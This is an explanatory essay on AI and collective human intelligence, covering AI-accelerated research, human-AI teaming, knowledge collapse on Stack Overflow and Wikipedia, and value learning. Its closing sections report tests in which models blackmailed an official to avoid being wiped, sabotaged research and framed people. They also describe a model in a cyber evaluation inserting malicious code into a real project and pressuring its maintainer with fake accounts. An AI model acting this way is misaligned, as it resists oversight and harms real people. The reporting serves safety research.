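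METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October trying to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its staff reviewed data on unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that they tentatively attributed 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up. The twofold estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

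Outsiders can't check the best evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of what its staff found informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, worked out what a doubling would imply in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Models improve partly because developers use more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. If each used to contribute half, better methods would have to contribute three times as much as before to double the total while computing power grows at its usual rate. Finding methods takes both researchers' effort and computers to run experiments on.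 If the two matter equally and the computers stay the same, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of effort, so tripling it takes nine times the effort. Cotra's range for this step is four to nine. She then raises her estimate to about ten because easy discoveries run out sooner when researchers work faster.

Anthropic's staff informally put the speed-up from AI at about 12 times, but people judge such speed-ups poorly. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks in their own projects when they could use AI tools, yet afterwards believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but there is no reason to think people have become better at judging their effect.

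If Cotra is right, researchers now get through a month's work in three days. The part that still needs a person must fit within those three days, so it is at most a tenth of what they used to do. People could remain essential to every project and still contribute a small and shrinking share of the effort. Their share would also limit further speedup, because once machines do the other nine-tenths almost instantly, research can only go faster if machines take over more of the last tenth.

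Heylighen's third claim is that self-improvement without contact with the world levels off. Levelling off would show up as shrinking gains from one generation of models to the next. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found no strong diminishing returns and no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz, a commentator who thinks the danger is extreme, says a naive extrapolation puts AI less than a year from fully improving itself. However, one year of faster progress is little to extrapolate from, and much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

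Still, the acceleration doesn't refute Heylighen, because his claim concerns a closed system, which no company is trying to build. The accelerated research is in close contact with the world. Each experiment produces a result nobody knew in advance, and people at least supervised all the work Anthropic measured in August.

### When a person helps and when a person gets in the way

The testable form of Heylighen's second claim is that an AI working with people gets better results than the same AI alone. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that compared people, an AI system and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone.

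Adding the AI helped when people were better than it to begin with, but adding people tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. In one of the experiments, people identified birds in photographs correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Combining people and AI also worked better for creating things, such as text or images, than for making decisions.

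A person who checks an AI's answers improves accuracy only by overruling it in cases where they are more likely to be right. If the AI is right 95% of the time and the person 80%, and the person overrules it in a random 10% of cases, accuracy falls to 93.5%. Picking the right cases takes a good sense of what the AI doesn't know. Birdwatchers evidently had that sense, but the people judging hotel reviews, who were barely better than chance, did not.

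The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI systems have improved far more since then than people have. If the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found still holds, the combination of person and AI should now win less often than it did. The same shift happened earlier in chess. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a tournament open to any mix of grandmasters and machines, because they were good at deciding which program to trust. Today a player who overrules the best programs usually makes the position worse.

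So the second claim is false for chess and probably for a growing part of mathematics, where agents found most of the autumn's results from a single prompt. But experiments of this type usually give the person and the AI the same information, which is the condition least favourable to people. In a real hospital, the nurse has seen the patient get out of bed, while the AI has only the notes. For work like hers, the combination should keep doing better until somebody connects the AI to cameras and sensors that capture what she sees, or until she writes down everything she notices.

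### Power, quartz and repair

A trained model needs electricity, replacements for chips that wear out, and buildings that keep the chips cool, and people currently provide all of these. Under a demanding definition that Cotra proposed in January 2026, a self-sufficient AI population is a set of AI systems, together with robots, factories and power plants, that could go on making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

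To meet this definition, the systems would have to repair the power grid as it broke down. They could make their programs more efficient and run more copies on existing chips for a while, but they would eventually need new chips. Making those would require mining high-purity quartz, turning it into silicon wafers and etching circuits onto them with some of the most complicated machines ever built. The systems would also have to find substitutes as materials ran out. Cotra thinks such a population could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She agrees that AI systems clearly lack the necessary abilities today.

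The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, where he and Cotra compared forecasts, he gave less than a 10% chance that AI would stop needing humans within 20 years. His median was 50 years, and he thought there was a 10–20% chance that it would never happen. Six years earlier, he wrote about small delivery robots that worked well on a university campus and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot, but the robots still aren't everywhere, and he can't point to a technical reason.

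Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about robot bodies. Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots aren't useful because their software is poor, a problem AI progress would fix. Lee thinks the hardware is also far behind, especially the hands, which lack a person's sense of touch. He adds that a human body repairs itself and works for decades. If a robot's elbow motor lasts a week, a million robots need 52 million repairs a year, and other robots have to do them.

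The number of robots needed also matters. Cotra says that factories make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. If they made 10,000 this year and doubled production every year, as makers of solar panels have sometimes done, they would have built about 10 million after ten years. Cotra imagines an AI population that needs millions of bodies, so this would fit her ten-year forecast if the robots lasted. Lee talks about 100 million to a billion, which would take at least 14 years at the same rate of growth.

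Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many people a highly automated economy would still need. Cotra suggested it might need thousands, to do odd jobs. Lee thinks tens of millions is more likely, because the odd jobs are spread all over the world. If a mine in Chile has one task that machines can't do, somebody has to be there to do it. The same goes for climbing telephone poles and crawling under buildings to connect cables.

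Some know-how was never written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan each know things like which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI systems on these tasks before anyone disappears, since chip production already holds the AI industry back. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently able system could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and learn from its mistakes, which is presumably how the workers in Taiwan learned it.

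Both replies are reasonable, but the second assumes that mistakes take little time or money. A chip factory costs billions of dollars, and a wafer takes months to pass through it, so trial and error is much slower there than with a proof checker. Cotra also considers a different route, in which very intelligent systems skip the factories by designing tiny self-copying machines, more like bacteria than robots. Nobody can estimate the odds of that with confidence.

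Both do expect that AI systems will eventually be able to run an economy if enough people wear cameras and follow instructions through earpieces. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything.

### Needing people's work without needing their consent

The view that trained models can stand alone is strongest when applied to people's past work, which the models needed but have already learned from. A writer who wants nothing more to do with AI can keep her future work offline, but she can't remove her old essays from a set of weights that thousands of people have downloaded. In practice, developers could train on those essays without her consent as long as they had access to them.

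Present work is different because people can stop doing it. If the lawyers who write practice cases, the technicians who maintain chip machines or the crews who repair power lines all refused, AI companies would have to give way or find replacements. Each group has this power only until a machine can do its job, so the groups will probably lose it at very different times. For now, the companies also depend on people who do no AI work, such as paying customers and officials who decide whether a data centre may connect to the grid.

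But needing someone's labour doesn't mean needing their agreement. Slave owners depended completely on the people they enslaved. Cotra points out that AI systems could manipulate or coerce people into building what they need, and could control the world while people still did essential physical jobs. Lee hopes that people with earpieces would not put up with such control. Workers coerced in this way would still be part of a network of humans and computers. That would fit Heylighen's prediction that intelligence needs the whole network, but it isn't the outcome he hoped for.

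## What happens to shared human knowledge when people ask models instead

If intelligence belongs to the network of people and computers, a tool that helps each person find and understand things should make the whole network smarter. But the network depends on what people tell each other, and someone who gets a good answer from a model has less reason to ask another person or to write the answer down where others can find it.

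Jason Burton and 27 co-authors described possible benefits and risks in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How can we make the best possible use of large language models*, they thought models could bring more people into a discussion by translating and helping them write. Models could also suggest ideas, summarise opinions and find points of agreement. But they feared that people would stop contributing to Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, and that models would leave out minority views. Leaving out minority views can create a false consensus. If ten committee members ask the same chatbot what informed people think and all get the same one-sided answer, those with doubts may keep quiet because they think they are alone.

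There is some evidence for the hopeful view that models can help people pool what they think. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a model mediate between people who disagreed about political questions. It read each person's written opinion, drafted a group statement from those opinions, and revised it after the group criticised the draft. Across more than 5,000 participants, people preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. That lead is modest, but unlike a human mediator, a model can serve many groups at once.

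### Fewer questions in public

The best evidence for the other half comes from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. In *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues studied activity on the forum in the first months after ChatGPT's launch. To control for declines that affected every forum, they compared it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell by 16% relative to the others. The version published in 2024 reports a 25% fall within six months.

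Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, gives the figures since then, from the site's public database.

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT launches) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The number of questions had already fallen by 47% from its peak before ChatGPT, and many users blame moderators who closed questions as duplicates and were rude to beginners. But that earlier fall was only about 7% a year. At that rate, the site would have received about 82,000 questions in September 2026.

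The number of questions people ask publicly can fall by more than the knowledge those questions add. If a hundred people ask how to reverse a list, only the first question adds to the public record. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 54,600 questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years after its launch, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. The easy questions disappeared mainly from popular topics, where models had the most text to learn from.

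Advanced questions on Stack Overflow are declining too, though more slowly than other questions. Han and colleagues conclude that complex knowledge persists, but their percentages are shares of a shrinking total. If the shares for Python held across the site, Stack Overflow received about 16,000 advanced questions in November 2022 and about 2,200 in December 2025, a fall of 86%.

Researchers disagree about who is leaving online question-and-answer communities. Kenny Ching at the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors for 17 months and found that those with the highest reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) reports that Junlei Du and colleagues at Beijing Normal University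 studied seven related communities and found that committed regulars barely changed, but that on the sites where AI answers best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by close to half. The findings may differ because the researchers studied different sites. Either pattern would hurt a community, though losing newcomers takes longer to show, because today's beginners would have been answering questions in five years.

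*Beyond Code* (2025) summarises a study by Gordon Burtch and colleagues, which found that ChatGPT reduced questions on Stack Overflow but had no effect on Reddit, where people go more for company and opinions.

Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes the company's October 2026 reply to reports that it was dead. Stack Overflow said that 64% of the developers it surveyed visit less often for simple questions, but that they still come to ask harder ones and to check AI answers. It has also opened a site where AI agents can post solutions and verify each other's. If that works, agents would coordinate through a shared page, as Wikipedia's editors do, and a public record could grow with fewer people writing it.

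For now, most answers from a chatbot stay in one person's chat history. Cornelißen points out that a Stack Overflow thread had a date, and often a comment warning that the solution stopped working in version 3. When a team asks a chatbot instead, five colleagues may get five slightly different answers to the same question. The AI company may be able to learn from all five conversations, while each colleague can learn only from their own.

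### Wikipedia's readers

Wikipedia has lost far less. According to the Pew Research Center, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen roughly 8% from the same months of 2024, and attributed the fall to generative AI and AI search summaries. Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise* explains that traffic rose unusually around May, and the foundation found that many of the apparent readers were bots built to avoid detection. The foundation arrived at the 8% figure after reclassifying visits from March to August.

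The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's newspaper, cites an outside estimate that visits to Wikipedia fell by 23% between 2022 and 2025. Its writer doubts that AI is the main cause and blames a generation that scrolls through fragments instead of searching for articles.

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) separates the two explanations better than a plain count can, by comparing English articles with their German and French versions before and after Google began showing AI summaries above its search results. A change in young people's habits should affect all three languages. Search traffic to the English versions fell substantially relative to the others, so the summaries caused at least part of the loss.

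These figures all measure readership. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reports that the foundation fears fewer visits will lead to fewer volunteers and donors. That is plausible, since editors start as readers and the incentives Heylighen described need an audience. But it is a forecast, and an encyclopedia with 8% fewer readers could easily keep its few thousand most active editors.

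### Better stories that resemble each other

Models can also make people's writing more alike, even when nobody writes less. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, while others could get either one idea or up to five from GPT-4. Six hundred readers rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI ideas. Access to five ideas raised the ratings for novelty by about 8% and for usefulness by about 9%, and the least creative writers gained the most. But the stories written with AI ideas were about 10% more similar to one another on the researchers' measure.

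Both results can hold because a story can get better while becoming more like the others. If 100 writers each take a plot from a model that suggests only ten, every story may be better than its author would have managed alone, but the collection will have at most ten plots.

Vishakh Padmakumar and He He found a similar loss in essays. Their 38 participants wrote alone, with a model that had only been pretrained, or with one that had also gone through post-training. Only the post-trained model made the essays more alike. The similarity came from the sentences the model wrote, while the parts people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before. Post-training may have this effect because human raters reward a certain sort of answer. The experiment was small, though, and used models from before ChatGPT.

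*Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* counts the different claims that 27 models made on 155 topics from 12 countries. Newer models made more, so variety seems to be increasing. But nearly all the models made fewer different claims than a basic web search turned up, and larger models made fewer than smaller ones.

A narrow answer can still be true. Andrew Peterson, a researcher at the University of Poitiers, gives the example of a user who asks what causes inflation and gets the reply "monetary policy", according to The Decoder. Some economists would agree, but the user never learns that others wouldn't.

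Having a person do the writing doesn't help much either. *RAG Collapse* (2026) describes a journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes the article herself. Software that detects AI text wouldn't flag the article, but other people will read her list, and the next model will be trained on it. Journalists copied each other's lists long before AI, but it took more effort.

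### Science under the lamp post

The largest study of this effect, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), covers 41.3 million natural science papers published between 1980 and 2025. The researchers trained a program to recognise papers that used AI, and it found about 311,000. One of them, James Evans, also co-wrote the cultural-technology article.

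Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. But their papers covered a narrower range of subjects. The researchers placed every paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then measured how wide an area equally large samples covered. The AI papers covered 4.63% less. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, so research gathered around a few popular results with little interaction among the scientists working on them.

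Hao and colleagues think the main reason is that AI works best where there is plenty of data, so scientists who use it move towards data-rich subjects.

Hao and colleagues write in their abstract that AI "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied", but their method can't support a claim that strong. They compared AI papers with other papers, and AI papers were only 0.75% of the total, so the range of topics across science as a whole may not have shrunk. Most of the AI papers also used older techniques than language models. The researchers call their evidence on language models preliminary and say they can't fully establish cause and effect. They measured well how the topics of AI papers differ from those of other papers, and that difference would matter much more if most scientists came to work with AI.

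### How common knowledge could run down

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) simulates a community whose members can learn either from the full range of what is known or, more cheaply, from an AI that leaves out rare and unusual knowledge. The public's picture of the world comes from what members learned most recently. When learning from the AI is 20% cheaper, that picture ends up 2.3 times further from the truth than when there is no discount. People can still choose to learn from the full range, and enough of them do so to prevent this if they know what the rare knowledge is worth.

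Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, study a different danger, that people stop adding to common knowledge. In their model, a good decision takes both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. An investor, for example, needs to know how shares and bonds work and when she will need the money. Learning about investing teaches her both. She keeps the benefit of understanding her own situation, but most of the benefit of her general knowledge goes to other people, through what she tells them or writes down. So even before AI, she learns less than would be best for the community.

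Let X be the community's stock of general knowledge, e the effort a person puts into learning, and A the accuracy of the AI's personal advice. How well she knows her own situation is

Y = s + ke + A,

where s is what she knows without trying and k is how much she learns from each unit of effort. In the simplest version of the model, she succeeds only if she gets both parts right, which happens with probability G(X) × G(Y). The function G rises with knowledge but flattens out. She chooses e to make that probability, minus the cost of her effort, as large as possible.

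A larger X therefore makes effort more worthwhile, because knowing when you will need your money is of little use if you don't know what a bond is. But a larger A makes it less worthwhile, because good advice has already taken her to the flat part of G.

General knowledge also goes out of date. If C is everything the community's members contribute in one period, and d is how much the world changes, the next period's stock is

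X(next) = 1 / (d + 1/(X + C)).

With a stock of 4, contributions of 4 and d = 1/8, contributions raise the stock to 8 and change in the world brings it back to 4, so the stock stays at 4. If good AI advice permanently halves contributions to 2, the stock falls but does not collapse, settling at about 3.1.

A collapse requires a feedback loop in which a smaller stock of shared knowledge makes effort less worthwhile, so people contribute less and the stock shrinks further. Whether the decline stops depends on how strongly people respond to the weaker incentive. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the threshold is an elasticity of 4, at which a 10% cut in the payoff to effort reduces effort by about a third. The reason is easiest to see when very little knowledge is left. If the stock then halves, the contributions needed to keep it steady fall to a quarter. The payoff to effort falls by a factor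 of √2, which at an elasticity of 4 also cuts effort to a quarter. If people respond less strongly than this, they still contribute enough for the stock to recover, but if they respond more strongly, it falls to zero.

In the second case, a community's knowledge sustains itself only if the stock is above a tipping point, and otherwise it disappears. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy no starting stock is large enough. So people can be better off at first, because each gets better advice, but end up much worse off.

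One remedy in the model is to limit how accurate the AI's advice may be. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) describes a two-stage version: a temporary ban on AI agents while people rebuild the shared stock of knowledge, then a permanent cap on accuracy. A government seems unlikely to tell hospitals to use a deliberately worse system. Better ways to pool what people learn are a more attractive remedy, and they are what the global brain's supporters always wanted. In the model, better pooling always helps because it raises the stock and makes effort more rewarding.

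### What the model assumes

All of this is a projection. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured the elasticity on which the result depends. Evidence from Stack Overflow suggests that people can contribute far less in public when a substitute appears, but writing for strangers is a hobby, and people may not cut back as much on learning their jobs. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves expect a smaller response in medicine, where doctors must train for years whatever the software can do.

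The same paper objects that the basic model doesn't let AI produce general knowledge. The mathematical results of 2026 show that this assumption is wrong for at least mathematics. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider an extended version in which AI makes some discoveries of its own. Knowledge then never falls to zero, but it can still settle at a low level unless AI's contribution is large. In mathematics that contribution is already large, and theorems don't go out of date. The model fits much better where knowledge is local and constantly changing, such as how a new version of a program behaves or which treatments work on this year's infections.

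Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, criticizes the model for a different reason. Each generation in it consists of identical people who choose their effort once and are then replaced. Real generations overlap, and older people teach younger ones, often without being asked. Robbins argues that including these older people would change the paper's conclusions about when knowledge is stable. It might also make the missing newcomers on Stack Overflow look more worrying, since experienced users can't teach people who never join.

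### People who learned from machines

Some people use AI to learn more, and Go players are the clearest case. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using a strong program to judge the quality of each. The quality of play had changed little for decades, but it rose after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before, and those moves were better than earlier novelties. This suggests that players did more than memorise the machine's openings, which would probably have made their games more alike.

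Chess players can even learn a program's ideas without having them explained in words. Lisa Schut and colleagues searched the internal workings of AlphaZero, a self-taught program related to AlphaGo Zero, for ideas that seemed absent from human games. They gave four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated these ideas, let them study the program's moves, and then tested them on new positions. All four improved, but the sample was tiny and some of the gain may have come from practice.

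Mathematicians have begun to do the same with the proofs of 2026. Huiberts, for example, built on a model's counterexamples in her work on the simplex method.

These experts wanted to get better and could check quickly whether a new idea worked, but ordinary workers can learn from models too. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,200 customer-support agents, some of whom got a program that suggested replies. Agents with the program solved about 15% more problems an hour, and beginners gained by far the most, apparently because it passed on the habits of the best agents. When the software broke down, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before getting it. The best agents gained almost nothing, which is a small example of the conflict between those who produce knowledge and those who distribute it.

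These cases may differ from that of the essay writers in whether people find out when the machine is wrong. A Go player who copies a move she doesn't understand soon loses a game. The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed in 1988 that even when copying takes less effort than learning for oneself, it doesn't necessarily make a population better off. Copying helps the copiers while few people do it, but as more do, more of what they copy is out of date, until copying is no better than finding things out for oneself. Katherine Collins and colleagues have simulated a population that can also learn from an AI, which in turn learns from the population. According to *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), adding the AI didn't remove Rogers's paradox, but letting people learn for themselves whenever a copied answer failed did.

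### Keeping variety

Some remedies are simple. In the study of 27 models, those that consulted documents before answering made more varied claims, though the size of the gain differed between countries. Cornelißen advises programmers to ask about open-source software in public forums and to write down any solution that took a chatbot more than five minutes.

In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) model an AI that collects people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. If the AI updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves what people learn, because the beliefs it collects increasingly reflect its own earlier answers. Several specialised systems, each learning from one community or subject, improve learning in every setting they consider. Replacing those systems with a single one for everyone makes people worse informed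 about at least one topic.

This is also theory, but the current market looks more like the second arrangement, since a handful of general models answer questions on every subject for more than a billion people. Burton and his co-authors want developers to disclose their training data and accept outside audits, which would at least let researchers see whose views a model leaves out.

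## Whether learning from humanity makes a model safer

Many early global brain writers expected an intelligence made of people to act in people's interests. Schneider calls this view utopian and thinks its supporters did not foresee social media bubbles, cyberattacks or AI systems that pursue the wrong aims.

Two separate arguments support the hope that learning from humanity makes a model safer. The inheritance argument is that a model that learns from human writing takes in human values along with the facts. The involvement argument is that people stay part of the system and can correct it when it goes wrong. If someone downloads a model, sets it to work and goes on holiday, the model keeps whatever values it inherited, but nobody is there to correct it. Conversely, a bank's old loan-scoring formula has no values, but a manager can overrule it.

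### Wishes, brooms and smiles

Before language models, people who worried about AI often imagined a machine that followed instructions literally. In one of Yudkowsky's parables, your mother is inside a burning building and you wish for her to be further from its centre. A genie could grant the wish by throwing her out of the building. You could add that she must survive, and then that she must not be burned, but the list would never end, because people care about so many things. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, illustrated the same worry with the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room.

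Language models rarely make this kind of mistake. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, concluded that MIRI's researchers should think alignment somewhat easier than they had. His argument depends on a distinction that many readers missed, between a machine that understands what people value but might keep quiet or lie about it, and a function that people can consult to rate outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. Barnett thought GPT-4 nearly provided the second, which is more useful. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about those ratings, or that MIRI had ever expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people.

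Barnett did claim that MIRI had expected the function itself to be hard to get. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Barnett guesses that MIRI's researchers expected machines to understand language only just before AGI, too late to help. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, has said that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect the language ability of GPT-3 and GPT-4 so early.

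Soares and Yudkowsky replied that they had always thought the main difficulty was what a machine wants. One of MIRI's older examples shows why knowledge isn't enough. People understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but use contraceptives anyway.

A critic of Barnett's post argued that a program could just as easily phone a stranger and ask what is good, and nobody thinks telephones have made AI safe. Another reader replied that a stranger couldn't follow the machine's reasoning or keep up with its decisions, but a language model inside the system could do both.

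Soares also doubted that a judge who does well on everyday dilemmas would be good enough for a very powerful system. Yudkowsky had told a story about this in a 2016 talk. Programmers build a machine to produce smiles, and at first it makes people happy. After an upgrade, it suggests injecting people with heroin. The programmers forbid drugs, so it plans to alter people's brains to produce their own opiates, and it behaves reassuringly in the meantime because it predicts that the programmers would object.

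A stronger search makes a judge's errors more dangerous. Suppose a judge scores 999 of every 1,000 outcomes correctly but gives the highest possible score to the other one, which is terrible. A system that picks an outcome at random will pick a terrible one 0.1% of the time. A system that compares 10,000 outcomes and takes the highest-scoring one will almost certainly pick a terrible one, because about ten of the 10,000 will be terrible. Real judges' mistakes won't all be this bad, but a stronger search will find more of them.

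Soares doubted that the next models, if trained only on text from before 1990, would propose an indirect answer when asked what a superintelligent machine should aim for. One such answer is to work out what people would want if they thought carefully. Safety researchers came up with answers like this after seeing how hard it was to list good outcomes directly.

Barnett was right that models don't act like literal-minded genies, at least for the systems people use now. A year later he restated his main point as a claim about behaviour, that models generally do what users mean. But how well a model does this in ordinary conversation is weak evidence of what it will do when it has a goal, tools and an opportunity to cheat.

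A model may not need to fully share human values to be safe. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that the most important thing is for an AI to reject options for rogue behaviour, whatever it thinks about the long-term future. Its motives could be very different from a person's, as long as they produce safe behaviour in every dangerous situation it actually meets. This is a lower standard than the one in the parables, and researchers can test whether a model meets it.

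### What models learned about AI from reading

*My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, by Quintin Pope, makes the optimistic case that training on human text makes AI systems more like people, and that developers can avoid bad behaviour by not rewarding it. A reader objected that this assumes everyone who builds AI is trying to make it safe. Anthropic's experience suggests another gap in Pope's advice, because a model can behave badly without ever having been rewarded for it.

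In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which models from several companies worked inside fictional firms. In one test, the model learned from emails that an official named Kyle was about to wipe it and that he was having an affair. Some models, including Anthropic's Claude 4 family, threatened to expose the affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations for the threats. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have rewarded them by accident. Training on other skills might have had a bad side effect. Or the safety training might have left a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

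They concluded that the gap in safety training, nearly all of which had consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools, was largely responsible. Reinforcement learning didn't make the behaviour worse, which counts against the other two explanations. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave it a name other than Claude.

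Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go. It had probably learned what to expect of an AI from science fiction, in which many AIs are villains. Shalizi and Farrell's account of agents as storybooks would predict much the same. If this is right, the model learned people's fears about AI along with their ethics, and it behaved in the way they feared.

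The researchers then tried several kinds of further training on Claude Sonnet 4. The figures are averages over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Further training | Amount, in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | 29 million | about 3% |
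| More examples with reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice examples are the most interesting because they look little like the tests. In each example, a person has a problem, such as a reasonable goal that would be easier to reach by breaking a rule, and the AI only helps them think it through. Yet training on these examples worked as well as training on 28 times as much text written to resemble the tests, and it led to better results in a broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in those tests but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

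Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the dilemmas and first answers for the advice examples, then rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's written statement of how Claude should behave. Training on these examples cut the model's misbehaviour from 22% of the tests to about 1%. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%. The model therefore understood good conduct well enough to write the examples that corrected its own behaviour. Its understanding of human values was usable and valuable, as Barnett said, but it had not been enough to control the model's behaviour, as Soares said.

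In a separate experiment, the researchers gave a model documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. The stories were unrelated to blackmail, and many were about difficult conversations with users. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical safety training can end up with different values if they are trained on different documents beforehand. A model's values therefore depend partly on which documents its developers choose, and the phrase "human values" hides that choice. Deciding which values to include is hard even when they all belong to one person. Goertzel and Pitt imagine a man, Bob Jones, who often longs to kill all Martians but deeply wants to be nonviolent. One could leave the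 killing out of his values because he would rather not want it, or out of humanity's values because hardly anyone else shares the wish. These reasons lead to different results when a cruel wish is popular, and many books express cruel wishes that were popular.

Kutasov and colleagues note that their tests cover only a few specific temptations, and they do not claim that the same training would stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating. Their models also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe, which suggests that the values had not fully become the models' own.

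### The model that attacked a maintainer

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well models could attack computer systems. The models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that normally stop models from helping with cyberattacks.

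TechSpot reports that AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, according to AISI, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and an OpenAI model took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%. That leaves one such run among the 79 by the other six models.

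In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Such an attack could reach everyone who installs the software. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the test in simulation to find out why the model did this. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. During the attacks it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were only part of the test. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was particularly marked in Mythos 5.

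This looks like the gap between understanding and caring. A milder reading is that the model assumed the targets were characters in a test and considered that they might be real only when someone raised the question. Even so, Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, whether or not the model reasons that it is in a simulation. A model may also have inherited this kind of inconsistency from people, since many drivers who text at the wheel would agree that it is dangerous.

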